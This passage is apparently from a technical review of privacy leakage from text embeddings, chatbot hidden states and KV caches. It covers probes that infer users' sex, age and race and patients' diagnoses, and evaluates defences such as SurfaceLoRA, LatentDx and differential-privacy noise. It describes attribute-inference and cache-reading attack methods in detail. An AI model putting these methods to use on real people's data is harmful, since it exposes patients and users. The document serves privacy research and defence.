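Agarwalla and Sayer tested each trait within one forum at a time, so the probes couldn't rely on men and women using different forums. A forum about basic income had the highest average lift across traits, and sex wasn't especially easy to predict even in forums about feminism.

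Several features of the study probably make the scores too high. Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait, and ran the full test only on those. Even the weakest results they report were selected this way, so the averages don't describe a typical forum. The best result, a lift of 0.443 for being under 25 in a forum about bipolar disorder, is the highest of many and may be partly due to luck.

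Some comments state the attribute being inferred. Agarwalla and Sayer note that users of finance forums write things like "I'm a single male", and Gjurković and colleagues took some of PANDORA's sex and age labels from comments such as "I'm 18 years old". Agarwalla and Sayer don't mention removing these comments, so their scores mix stated and unstated information.

The probes may also have recognised individual writers, since Agarwalla and Sayer don't report keeping each user's comments on one side of the train/test split. In PANDORA, sex is known for only 3,084 users and age for 2,324, and the users whose sex is known wrote between two and three thousand comments each on average. If one woman often writes about her greyhound, a probe could learn to associate the dog with female writers and label her test comments correctly for that reason.

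Wrong labels usually have the opposite effect and lower a probe's score. Users reported their own traits, mostly in the short descriptions beside their usernames, and some may have lied or joked. The users are also an unusual group, since almost all of them had reported the result of a personality test.

### Probing a chatbot's hidden states

A chatbot computes hidden states for everything a user types, and a probe can use them just as it uses an embedding. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could identify a user's age group, sex, education and socioeconomic status with at least 94% accuracy. They tested the probes on conversations in which language models played users with these attributes.

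Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the same conversations. It used only weighted counts of short sequences of words and letters, with no hidden states, and did about as well as the probes:

| Attribute | Always the commonest group | Probe on hidden states | Word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Sex | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% |
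| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% |

An attacker wouldn't care whether a probe relied on simple wording or on the chatbot's inferences. But the comparison suggests the invented users made their attributes unusually obvious. The simple classifier had also learnt patterns specific to the models that played those users. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy dropped to 76–90% for the three attributes that could be compared.

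*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) describes probes that decode users' sex, race and class with high precision. The users in its 2,500 synthetic training dialogues stated all three attributes outright.

Probes do much worse on real people. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the vector of the last token in each conversation. They used PRISM and another 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States, all of whom had reported their own attributes. Unlike Agarwalla and Sayer, they made sure no participant appeared in both the training and test data.

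The best macro-F1 scores were about 0.4 when a probe classified people into all the groups for an attribute, and about 0.7 when it distinguished two equally large groups, where guessing would give 0.5. These are the best results across many layers and attributes, so a typical probe did worse. Many of the two-group tests compared extremes, such as people aged 18–24 and people over 55. The easiest attribute to predict was English proficiency, which is visible in almost every sentence.

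### Reading the text instead

A language model that reads the text itself gives some idea of how much personal information there is to find. In the best-known test, by Staab and colleagues (2023), GPT-4's first guess about Reddit users was right 84.6% of the time. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that the data from that test are not public because of privacy concerns, and builds a replacement by the same method, collecting Reddit posts and labelling them by hand. This method favours the attacker, because annotators can only label what they can work out. The 84.6% therefore partly measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, and it excludes users whose writing revealed nothing.

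Tests with self-reported attributes have produced lower scores. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the two they probed, to infer seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. It identified sex correctly 58.6% of the time and English proficiency 70.4%, compared with 49.8% and 58.9% for always guessing the most common group. It did no better than that baseline on the other five attributes, and much worse on education (33.0% against 59.7%). The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing time, so it may score higher with reasoning on.

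A single conversation may simply contain too little information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They first used the same model to remove messages in which users declared their age, sex, family role, religion or ethnicity. The table shows weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the groups in proportion to their size:

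| Attribute | Always the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Sex | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The high score for country probably reflects some stated information, because the instructions for removing messages didn't cover places. Zaman and Garimella also ran a program that finds place names, but they describe using it to count disclosures, not to remove them. The model's explanations mention local slang and currency, and many Brazilians were easy to place because they wrote in Portuguese.

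### How much does a vector lose?

The most direct comparison of vectors and text concerns politics, not sex or age. Lee and colleagues used 22,265 debate posts and collections of Reddit comments to predict whether the writers were Republicans or Democrats. They trained several conventional classifiers on word counts and on vectors from Sentence-BERT, a family of embedding models. They also gave the text to GPT-4o.

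On individual debate posts, the best classifier using vectors scored a macro-F1 of 0.57, the best using word counts scored 0.62, and GPT-4o scored 0.65. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the vector classifier's improvement over guessing was a little under half of GPT-4o's. On Reddit texts about subjects other than politics, the vector classifier scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.61, so the vector classifier's improvement was about three-quarters of GPT-4o's. No word-count classifier scored higher than the vector classifier on the Reddit texts.

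These shares measure the loss only approximately. GPT-4o had already learned many associations between language and politics, while the other classifiers had to learn them from the labelled texts, so a better classifier might recover more from the same vectors. The full-text scores can also be too low. On PRISM, Kimi read the full text and still did worse than always naming the most common group, so its score isn't an upper limit on what the text reveals.

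Gjurković and colleagues predicted users' sex, region and age more accurately from words than from vectors. For sex, a classifier using short sequences of words and letters had a macro-F1 of 0.90, while a neural network using BERT vectors of users' comments had 0.84. For region, the scores were 0.63 with words and 0.48 with vectors. For age, the correlation between predicted and true ages was 0.75 with words and 0.40 with vectors.

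The comparison isn't quite fair, because the word-based classifier used up to 1,000 comments per user and the neural network used only the last 100. Gjurković and colleagues found that the extra comments added at most five points, which could explain most of the gap for sex but not the gap for age. The BERT vectors may have lost information about age, or the 2,324 users whose ages were known may have been too few to train the network.

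### One comment or many

The two studies of PANDORA suggest that having several vectors from one person helps a lot. With the vector of a single comment, Agarwalla and Sayer's probes would have scored a macro-F1 of about 0.59 for sex if the groups had been equal in size. With the vectors of 100 comments, Gjurković and colleagues' network scored 0.84. The studies used different embedding models and classifiers, so the number of comments may not explain all of the improvement, but simple arithmetic suggests that it could.

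Suppose an attacker guesses a user's sex from each of n comments, and each guess has a probability p of being right. If the guesses are independent and n is odd, the majority is right with this probability:

P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comments out of n. With p = 0.59, the majority of 25 guesses is right about 82% of the time, and the majority of 101 guesses about 97% of the time.

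Guesses from the same person's comments aren't independent, which may be why 100 vectors gave 0.84 rather than 0.97. If a woman writes mostly about subjects that men favour, many of her comments will suggest that she is a man, and collecting more of them won't help. Extra comments cancel out random variation between texts, but not consistent differences between a person and the average for their group.

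Lee and colleagues found a similar improvement for politics. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on non-political Reddit texts rose from 0.61 for single texts to 0.80 for whole users, who had contributed an average of about 23 texts each. To reach 0.80, the researchers counted only the model's most confident guesses. These users may have been easier to classify than most, since the researchers chose them for their popular comments in two partisan forums.

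More text doesn't always help much. Zaman and Garimella measured how much of a user's ChatGPT history the model needed before it settled on the right answer. The median was 5% for sex, the smallest amount they tested, and 70% for age. These medians exclude users the model got wrong, and the median for sex was 5% for men but 20% for women. A model that predicts "male" unless the text suggests otherwise will be right about most men immediately, without using any information about them.

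To combine vectors, an attacker has to know which ones belong to the same person. Many databases store a user ID beside each vector, which makes this easy. Without the ID, an attacker might be able to group some of the vectors using authorship attribution.

### What the accuracy means for one person

The chance that a prediction is right depends on the mix of people being classified as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Gjurković and colleagues built a classifier that correctly predicted the sex of about 89% of PANDORA users from the words of their comments. It mislabeled 14.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men. At those error rates, in a forum where half the users are women, 91% of the people it labels as women would be women. In a forum where only 20% are women, the figure would be 73%, because there are many more men to mislabel.

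The prediction from a single comment is much less useful. Suppose a probe correctly labels 59% of women and 59% of men. In the forum with 20% women, only 26% of the people it labels as women would be women, so the best guess for each of them would still be "man".

Errors are also more common for some people than for others. In Zaman and Garimella's test, the model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It tended to classify users who asked about software or finance as men, and those who wrote fluent English as American. It recognised about half of the Pakistani users. Gjurković and colleagues likewise found that their classifier was more likely to mistake a woman for a man if a personality test had classed her as a "thinking" type. Unusual people may therefore be harder to expose, but they also face a greater risk that someone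 will treat a wrong guess about them as fact.

An attacker can keep only the guesses a model is confident about. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its macro-F1 was about 0.5, no better than chance, for guesses with the lowest rating and above 0.8 for those with the highest. The overall scores were 0.65 for debate posts and 0.62 for Reddit texts, so people whose writing leads to the most confident guesses are much more exposed than average.

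## What do vectors of clinical notes reveal about patients?

A clinical note mainly describes the patient rather than its author, and usually contains far more personal detail than a review or a question to a chatbot. In one study of hospital notes, a probe on pooled vectors predicted patients' recorded sex almost perfectly, but predicted recorded race only moderately better than chance. Hospitals often want their vectors to contain diagnoses, so diagnoses raise a different problem.

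### An early warning from word vectors

Before embeddings of whole texts became common, many researchers used word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. A model learns these numbers from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text. A research group could publish word vectors learnt from medical notes while keeping the notes private. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2020) investigates whether publishing such vectors could expose patients.

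The researchers used 400,000 consultation notes whose holder had already replaced patients' names with invented ones. They treated the invented names as real and deleted 99% of them, to imitate an automatic name remover that misses a few. This left 650 full names, made up of 1,054 different first names and surnames. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already picked these out of the word list and wanted to know which ones belonged to the same person. One person's names tend to occur in the same places, so their vectors should be close.

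The attacker guessed that each of the 600 closest pairs belonged to the same patient, and 411 of these guesses (68.5%) were right. The correct pairs cover at most 63% of the 650 names left in the notes. But when the model learnt its vectors from only one neighbouring word at a time, no more than 8.5% of the pairs were right.

Linking the names to diagnoses was much harder. Abdalla and colleagues compared each name's distance from the patient's own billing codes, which indicate suspected diagnoses, with its distance from all other codes. With one type of word vector, the two distances differed significantly for 70% of patients, but patients' names were further from their own codes than from other people's. When the researchers used these distances to guess diagnoses from random lists of 30, the first guess was right at most 8% of the time. A statistically significant difference can be too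 small for an attacker to use, and the researchers describe the risk as small.

They recommend replacing names with invented ones instead of deleting them, so that any real names the program misses are hidden among the fakes. Their attack exposes people whose notes were used to create the vectors. Someone who has a vector of a particular patient's notes can learn much more.

### Recorded race and sex in hospital notes

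Liu and colleagues studied a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that generates a short account of a patient's hospital stay from the discharge note. They removed the hospital's own account from each note and used it as the reference answer. The notes came from a Boston hospital and covered 2008 to 2019.

After the model had read a note and before it wrote anything, the researchers took two vectors from its final layer. One was the last-token vector, and the other was pooled over both the instructions and the note. A hospital might log the first to monitor the system and use a vector like the second for search.

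Liu and colleagues took the race labels from registration records and sorted them into five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. They stress that these labels are administrative categories and can be wrong. About 72% of the records were for White patients, so they balanced the groups for the probes. They trained the probes on 20,000 records and also ran a smaller test on recorded gender, with two equal groups.

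The table shows the accuracy of linear probes before and after the researchers applied their defence, SurfaceLoRA:

| Vector | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.22–0.24 | 0.203 | 0.769 | 0.700 |
| Pooled | about 0.32 | about 0.32 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled vector revealed more than the last-token vector in both tests. One likely reason is that the model uses the last-token vector to choose the first word of its summary, which takes little information about the patient's background. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging also collects weak clues from many parts of the note.

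The gender result mostly concerns an attribute that the notes state explicitly. The collection contains only notes with a "Sex" section. The researchers shortened long prompts, which may have removed that section from some notes, but words such as "he" and "her" would usually remain.

Even so, 99.7% is striking for prompts of about 1,000 tokens, where a single word hardly affects the average. Traces of the patient's sex occur throughout a note, and a probe can combine them. Long texts are much harder to invert, but their length may offer little protection against a probe for an attribute that recurs often.

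The attack reveals little about patients' race. By the formula given earlier, an accuracy of 0.32 across five equal groups provides about 0.06 bits of information per patient, compared with 0.97 bits for gender, where accuracy is 0.997.

The real mix of patients makes the race predictions weaker still. Hispanic patients accounted for 5.6% of the records. Suppose the probe labels 32% of each group correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four groups. It would then label 32% of Hispanic patients and 17% of everyone else as Hispanic, and the chance that a patient with this label was recorded as Hispanic would be:

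0.056 × 0.32 / (0.056 × 0.32 + 0.944 × 0.17) ≈ 10%

The prediction nearly doubles the probability, but it would still be wrong nine times out of ten. Such a prediction might help someone choose whom to target from a large database, but it reveals little about any one patient.

### Training the model to hide race

SurfaceLoRA retrains the language model so that a chosen vector becomes less useful for predicting a chosen attribute. It builds on LoRA, a cheap method of retraining that adds small sets of weights to a model and leaves the original weights alone. In the main experiment, the chosen vector was the last-token vector and the attribute was recorded race. Each training step works as follows:

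1. The language model practises writing summaries. Its error is L_summary.
2. A small classifier, called the discriminator, predicts race from the last-token vectors of a balanced group of patients. Its error is L_race.
3. The discriminator's weights change to lower L_race, so it gets better at predicting race.
4. The language model's added weights change to lower L_summary − λ × L_race.

The minus sign in the last step means the language model improves its score by making the discriminator's errors larger. The number λ sets the weight of this goal relative to writing good summaries. If λ is 0, the model learns only to write summaries. After training, the researchers discard the discriminator and test the vectors with new probes.

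With λ = 0.02, a linear probe on the last-token vector had an accuracy of 0.203 (95% confidence interval 0.188 to 0.219), and a small neural network scored 0.206. The summaries scored 14.5 on ROUGE-L, a 100-point measure of how closely a summary's wording follows the hospital's own, only slightly below the 14.9 of a model trained only to write summaries.

The defence probably removed less than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues saved the model at several points during training and chose a version using a separate set of 2,500 records, on which it scored 0.223. The average of 0.223 and 0.203 is 0.213, almost the same as the 0.214 they report in another comparison for a last-token vector with no defence, so the 0.203 was probably partly luck.

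The effect also faded with more training. After 2,000 steps, the race probe scored 0.227 on the model with λ = 0.02 and 0.230 on the model trained only to write summaries. Raising λ to 0.5 made the summaries much worse, with ROUGE-L dropping to 7.2, and still didn't hide race, since the probe scored 0.228.

The defence looked more effective in two further experiments. With a Qwen model, accuracy fell from 0.228 without retraining to 0.200 with the defence, and on a second collection of notes it fell from 0.212 to 0.200. The defence may well reduce leakage a little, but the last-token vector didn't leak much to begin with.

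The pooled vector leaked more and was also harder to protect. SurfaceLoRA left the accuracy of predictions from it at about 0.32 because the training had targeted only the last-token vector. When the researchers targeted the pooled vector directly and used a stronger discriminator, the lowest accuracy they reached was 0.308. A hospital that tested only its last-token vectors could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the pooled vectors in its search index.

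Liu and colleagues also tried instructing the model to stay neutral about demographics. The probe still scored 0.234, and 46% of the summaries contained general terms such as "race" or "ethnicity", apparently because the instruction had introduced the subject.

### The same clues in readable summaries

A language model could also predict race from the hospital's own summaries, with 29.8% accuracy. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 32.8%, about the same as the probe on the pooled vector. Doctors wrote these summaries, so Llama can't have added the clues.

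Liu and colleagues found terms for particular racial groups in fewer than 1% of the model-written summaries. They suggest that other illnesses, medicines, social history and patterns of care may provide clues to race instead, but didn't test which matter. They also don't report how often the source notes mention race outright.

Someone who is allowed to read the summaries therefore learns little more about race from the vectors. The vectors matter when someone has them but none of the text. A hospital that wanted to hide race completely would also have to change the summaries, which could mean removing facts that doctors need.

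### What cancer patients' vectors contain

Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, used vectors to try to predict how long patients at a hospital in Essen, Germany, would survive after starting treatment. They had notes and discharge reports, all written before treatment, for 2,708 people with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, turned each patient's documents into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

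To see what the vectors contained, the researchers trained logistic regressions to predict known facts about the patients. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Attribute | Cancer | Balanced accuracy | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver metastases | Colon | 0.83 | Language model reading the notes |
| Sex | Lung | 0.76 | Hospital database |
| Complicated course of disease | Colon | 0.75 | Language model reading the notes |
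| Squamous cell carcinoma | Lung | 0.73 | Hospital database |
| Sex | Colon | 0.69 | Hospital database |
| Pain | Lung | 0.69 | Language model reading the notes |
| Breathlessness | Lung | 0.66 | Language model reading the notes |
| Breathlessness | Colon | 0.52 | Language model reading the notes |

The labels for liver metastases, pain and breathlessness came from Llama 4 Scout, a language model that read the same documents BGE-M3 embedded, so the documents must have mentioned most of these features or contained strong evidence of them. Some labels may rest on indirect evidence, because the researchers told Llama to infer features as well as extract them. A "complicated course of disease" is more of a judgement about the whole record, and a doctor may not have used the phrase.

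The sex labels came from the hospital's database, and Kiermeyer and colleagues don't report how often sex was stated in the notes. German notes would normally reveal it, since the word for a male patient is "Patient" and the word for a female patient is "Patientin", so it is best to treat sex as stated here too.

The 0.76 for sex is far below the 0.997 in the Boston notes, but this doesn't prove that BGE-M3 discards more information than Llama. The German researchers had fewer patients to train on. They also reduced each vector from 1,024 numbers to 30 for their survival predictions. If they did the same before predicting sex, that step may have removed much of the relevant information.

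The result for breathlessness in colon cancer is also weak evidence about what the vectors contain. Fewer than 10% of these patients had the label, so the classifier had at most about 80 positive examples to learn from. When an attribute is this rare, an ordinary logistic regression often predicts "no" for everyone, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 even if the vectors contain useful information. The classifier scored 0.66 for lung cancer patients, of whom between 26% and 37% had the label, depending on cancer stage.

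A high score can also mislead. Liver metastases occur in advanced colon cancer, so a classifier might score well by recognising advanced disease without finding any mention of the liver. The labels also contain errors. When experts checked Llama's judgements of symptoms and general condition for 50 patients with each cancer, its macro-F1 was 0.73 for lung cancer and 0.86 for colon cancer.

The survival predictions come closer to revealing something that nobody wrote down. Kiermeyer and colleagues measured them with the C-index. Among pairs of patients where it is known who died first, this is the share in which the model gave that person the higher risk, so guessing scores 0.50. For lung cancer, a model given the stage, age, sex and tumour type scored 0.64. Adding the vectors raised this to 0.69, so they revealed something about survival beyond those facts, which is conditional leakage. For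 colon cancer, the increase from 0.66 to 0.68 could be due to chance.

### Cached states and the name of a disease

Hospitals might also exchange a much larger by-product of language models, the KV cache. When a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The model stores these vectors in the cache so that it can refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again.

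Unlike a pooled embedding, the cache grows with every token. A 300-token prompt in a model with 28 layers produces 2 × 28 × 300 = 16,800 vectors. The cache also keeps the tokens in order, and the model that created it can continue writing from it as if it had just processed the prompt. Anyone with the cache and a copy of the model can therefore ask the model what the prompt contained.

*LatentDx* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested this in a simulated network of hospitals that help each other diagnose rare diseases. One hospital sends out a list of a patient's symptoms. Each of the others finds a similar past case in its own records, and its language model reads the symptoms and that case. The hospitals then send their models' cached states, not text, to a central model that makes the diagnosis. The experiment divided 8,022 published cases of 235 diseases among the simulated hospitals.

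The attacker intercepts what a hospital sends and tries to find the disease in the past case. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks on three language models, and also measured how well each attack worked when the attacker intercepted nothing. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Attack | Nothing intercepted | Full cache | LatentDx's compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model to fill in the disease and symptoms | 0.00 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.05–0.20 |
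| Probe | 0.17 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Decoder trained to reconstruct the case | 0.27 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.38–0.40 |

The first attack recovered the disease from the full cache in 88% or 89% of cases for two of the models. A simpler request, to repeat the case word for word, recovered it in at least 99% of cases for all three models.

These rates are very high, but the attack recovered a stated diagnosis and didn't have to infer one, because the prompt began with a similar past patient who "has a rare disease" and included the disease's name. That past patient is the victim, not the one whose symptoms the hospitals are discussing. As with other attacks that use vectors for every token, the rates don't carry over to a database with one embedding per note.

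With LatentDx, the defence, the hospital sends a much smaller set of cached states. After reading the prompt, the hospital's model runs for 32 more steps without writing any words. At each step, a small trained layer turns the latest hidden state into the next input. The hospital sends only the cached states from these steps and from two markers around them. Training adjusts the layer so that the central model makes the right diagnosis.

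For one model, LatentDx reduced the trained decoder's success from 0.97 to 0.40, a fall of 59%. But the attacker could reach 0.27 without intercepting anything, because it could get a hint of the disease from the symptoms the hospitals had already shared. The advantage from interception therefore fell by about 81%, from 0.70 to 0.13.

Some leakage has to remain, because LatentDx works by giving the central model compressed states that contain information about the diseases hospitals found in similar past patients. Using these states, the central model identified the right disease 59% to 73% of the time in the main tests.

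### When nobody names the diagnosis

A note can identify an illness through the patient's drugs, symptoms and procedures. How much a drug reveals depends on how many other reasons there are to take it. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have diabetes, and 60% of them take metformin, compared with 1% of other patients. The chance that someone who takes metformin has diabetes is then:

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 87%

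Suppose 10% of patients have migraine, and 20% of those with migraine take propranolol, which doctors also prescribe for high blood pressure, tremor and anxiety. If 5% of other patients take it too, the chance that someone on propranolol has migraine is only 31%. But propranolol, a dark room and nausea together suggest migraine much more strongly than propranolol alone.

Procedures also vary in how strongly they point to a diagnosis. Regular dialysis almost always means kidney failure, while a chest X-ray could be done for dozens of reasons. An attacker could use a probe or matching to exploit the stronger links, as with the forum post about levothyroxine.

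The search step in the LatentDx experiments offers some evidence that vectors of symptoms can lead to a diagnosis. To find similar past cases, Wang and colleagues represented each patient by a weighted average of the embeddings of their symptoms:

patient vector = Σ wₜ vₜ / Σ wₜ

Here vₜ is the embedding of symptom t, and wₜ is its weight, which is larger for rarer symptoms. The calculation doesn't use the name of the disease. Each hospital then looked for the past case whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the new patient's.

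In one comparison, three hospitals each sent only the disease name and similarity score of the case closest to a new patient's. Given these and the patient's symptoms, a language model made the right diagnosis 67% to 72% of the time, as judged by a second model that accepted different names for the same disease. With the symptoms alone, the first model was right 11% to 24% of the time. Most of the correct diagnoses therefore depended on the cases that the vectors had found.

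An attacker with a patient's symptom vector and a collection of labelled cases could run the same search, but would probably do somewhat worse, because the language model in this test was also given the symptoms as text. The published cases were also unusually clean, with about ten relevant symptoms each and no unrelated medical history or personal details. An ordinary hospital note often includes such details, so its vector would be much noisier.

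An attacker could infer a patient's attributes from measurements of their physical condition, without any text. *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (Liao and Voldman, 2024) trained models on intensive-care measurements recorded over time. The models learnt to predict death in hospital or the severity of organ failure, without being given the patient's sex, age, race or other illnesses. The researchers then predicted these attributes from the models' hidden states. The best AUROC was 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for being above or below the median age, 0.810 for race, 0.916 for kidney disease and 0.941 for severe liver disease.

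Measurements of a failing organ can be expected to reveal a disease of that organ, but the result for race is more surprising. Its AUROC is higher than the 0.62 to 0.66 that Liu and colleagues found for the hospital's own summaries, though the two studies chose different patients and grouped race differently, so this doesn't show that measurements reveal more than text. When Liao and Voldman tested their models on another database without retraining them, the AUROC for sex fell to between 0.654 and 0.729, so some of what the models had learnt must have been specific to the first database.

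None of these experiments directly tests whether the vector of an ordinary note reveals a diagnosis that the note doesn't name. Researchers could test this by deleting a disease's names, abbreviations and codes from a set of notes, embedding what remains, and training a probe to predict the hospital's recorded diagnosis. They should also train a classifier to predict the diagnosis from each patient's list of drugs and procedures. If the probe did no better than the classifier, the vector would add nothing for someone who already had the list, though it would still expose the diagnosis to someone who didn't.

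### Who may read a diagnosis?

Many applications that use hospital vectors need the patient's diagnosis, but most don't need the patient's race. The search tools described earlier need the diagnosis, and a survival model for cancer patients needs data on how far the cancer has spread.

If a hospital's program can identify heart failure from a vector with 90% accuracy, anyone else with the vector and a copy of the program can do the same. An outsider without the program may be able to train a similar one from labelled vectors. Changing the vectors to prevent this would also stop the hospital's program from working, unless the hospital had a secret key or other information that the outsider lacked. A high leakage rate for diagnoses may therefore simply mean that the vectors contain the information the hospital needs.

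For diagnoses, the most important questions are who can obtain the vectors and what they are already allowed to know. A doctor who can open the notes learns nothing new from their vectors. An outside company that monitors the software for faults does not need diagnoses, and the hospital may be able to send it error counts and response times instead of the vectors.

The hardest cases involve someone entitled to only part of the information, such as a research partner who may know that patients have lung cancer but not what other illnesses they have. The vectors from Essen also predicted whether a lung cancer patient had cardiovascular disease, with a balanced accuracy of 0.67. If the partner needs only an estimate of survival, the hospital can run the model itself and send the estimate. The estimate still reveals something about the patient's health, but much less than a vector that anyone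 can probe for other conditions.

If the partner does need the vectors, the hospital should assume, to be safe, that the partner can read from them any diagnosis mentioned in the notes, and should apply the same access rules to the vectors as to the text. Kiermeyer and colleagues processed all their patients' reports within the hospital's own network. This arrangement adds little risk if everyone who can open the vectors could already open the notes.

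## How far does adding noise lower the leakage rate?

A hospital that has to share its vectors can add random noise to them first. Enough noise defeats any attack but also makes the vectors useless for search, so the hospital has to find an amount that stops attacks and keeps search usable. In the most detailed test so far, noise cut the recovery of stated details from hospital notes by between a half and three-quarters. But that test used an attack that works poorly on noisy vectors, and the test's privacy guarantee is much weaker than it looks.

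### What the privacy budget limits

Differential privacy limits how much any released result can reveal about the data behind it. In the local version, whoever holds the data adds the noise before sharing anything. A method M satisfies it if the following holds for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs:

P(M(x) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in O)

The number ε is the privacy budget. If it is small, a noisy vector is almost as likely to have come from one text as from any other, so the recipient learns little. But the rule has to hold for every pair of texts, however different, and that usually takes too much noise for the vectors to be useful. Researchers who protect embeddings therefore tend to use metric local differential privacy, which multiplies ε by the distance d between the two vectors:

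P(M(x) is in O) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P(M(x′) is in O)

With ε = 10 and two vectors a distance of 1 apart, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a recipient initially thinks the two notes behind those vectors are equally likely to be the source, the noisy vector can shift those odds from even to as far as 22,000 to 1, so the rule guarantees very little privacy. Similar texts get more protection. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 0.28 apart, so their factor is about 17. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, it is about 1.4 million.

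The standard way to satisfy this rule is the generalised Laplace mechanism, which adds a noise vector z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. To generate the noise, a program picks a random direction and then draws a length that averages n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions in the embedding. GTR-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, according to Hugging Face's *gtr t5 base*, so ε = 10 should give noise with an average length of about 77.

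Noise of that length would hide far more than the factor of 22,000 suggests, because the factor gets that high only when the noise points along the line joining the two vectors. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* that in high dimensions the noise is nearly always almost perpendicular to any given vector. If two vectors are 1 apart, noise of length 77 typically shifts the result by about 2.8 in either direction along the line between them, nearly three times the distance between them. An attacker choosing between the two would be right only about 57% of the time.

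*Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) tests both this mechanism and an alternative, the Purkayastha mechanism, which changes the direction of a vector of length 1 but not its length. The probability density of each replacement vector falls exponentially with its angle from the original. At ε = 10 in a space with 768 dimensions, the most likely angle is still about 89°, because vastly more directions lie near a right angle to the original than near the original. With 16 dimensions, it would be about 54°.

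In their tests, noise reduced accuracy far less when the vectors had fewer dimensions. They trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative from noisy vectors, again with ε = 10. With 768 numbers per vector, accuracy was 51% for the Purkayastha mechanism and 55% for the Laplace one, compared with 92% without noise. When a trained layer first reduced each vector to 16 numbers, both mechanisms reached 92%. Sixteen numbers are enough to classify a film review as positive or negative, but a search index that covers many subjects needs more.

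Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer a film's genre from the vector of a review. Noise with ε = 8 lowered its accuracy from 66% to 28%, because it labelled every review "action", the most common genre. *DP-Forward* (2023), by the same researchers, adds noise to the hidden states of all of a text's tokens. This lowered the success of attribute inference by about 41 percentage points, again to the level of always guessing the most common value. These results are encouraging for attributes that the text doesn't state, but the vectors were only used for a few narrow tasks.

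### How SPARSE aims its noise

The Laplace mechanism treats all the numbers in a vector alike. Tsai and colleagues argue that some of them reveal much more than others about a particular kind of detail, such as a patient's age. Their method, SPARSE, tries to find those numbers and put most of the noise there:

1. The owner of the data lists the words to protect, such as ages or names of diseases.
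2. A program collects sentences that contain these words and makes a copy of each sentence without them.
3. The embedding model turns both versions into vectors.
4. A small neural network learns to distinguish the two versions. It sees each vector only through a mask, which multiplies every number by a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the mask along with the network, and a penalty pushes as many mask values as possible towards 0.
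5. The program rescales the mask values so that they average 1. It then generates Laplace noise and multiplies each number in it by the square root of the matching mask value.

Suppose a vector has two numbers and the mask is (0.9, 0.1). Rescaling the mask gives (1.8, 0.2), and the square roots are about 1.34 and 0.45. Multiplying Laplace noise of (0.5, 0.5) by these roots gives (0.67, 0.22), so the first number gets three times as much noise as the second. The rescaling keeps the total noise roughly the same as in the Laplace mechanism.

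Training a mask on 10,000 examples took about 25 minutes. After that, adding the noise took 48 millionths of a second per vector, compared with 40 for Laplace noise and 33,200 for the Purkayastha mechanism.

### Protected rates and their cost

Tsai and colleagues tested the three mechanisms on the collections they had used to measure leakage without protection. The table gives the token-match leakage at ε = 10, and the last column compares SPARSE with the unprotected baseline:

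| Stated detail | Laplace | Purkayastha | SPARSE | Fall with SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, MIMIC-III | 43% | 43% | 28% | 68% |
| Symptom, MIMIC-III | 38% | 31% | 29% | 65% |
| Disease, MIMIC-III | 23% | 23% | 18% | 74% |
| Age, MIMIC-III | 32% | 32% | 29% | 50% |
| Sex, PII-Masking-300K | 42% | 44% | 34% | 61% |
| Country, PII-Masking-300K | 40% | 41% | 35% | 58% |
| State, PII-Masking-300K | 37% | 38% | 34% | 55% |
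| City, PII-Masking-300K | 33% | 34% | 29% | 58% |

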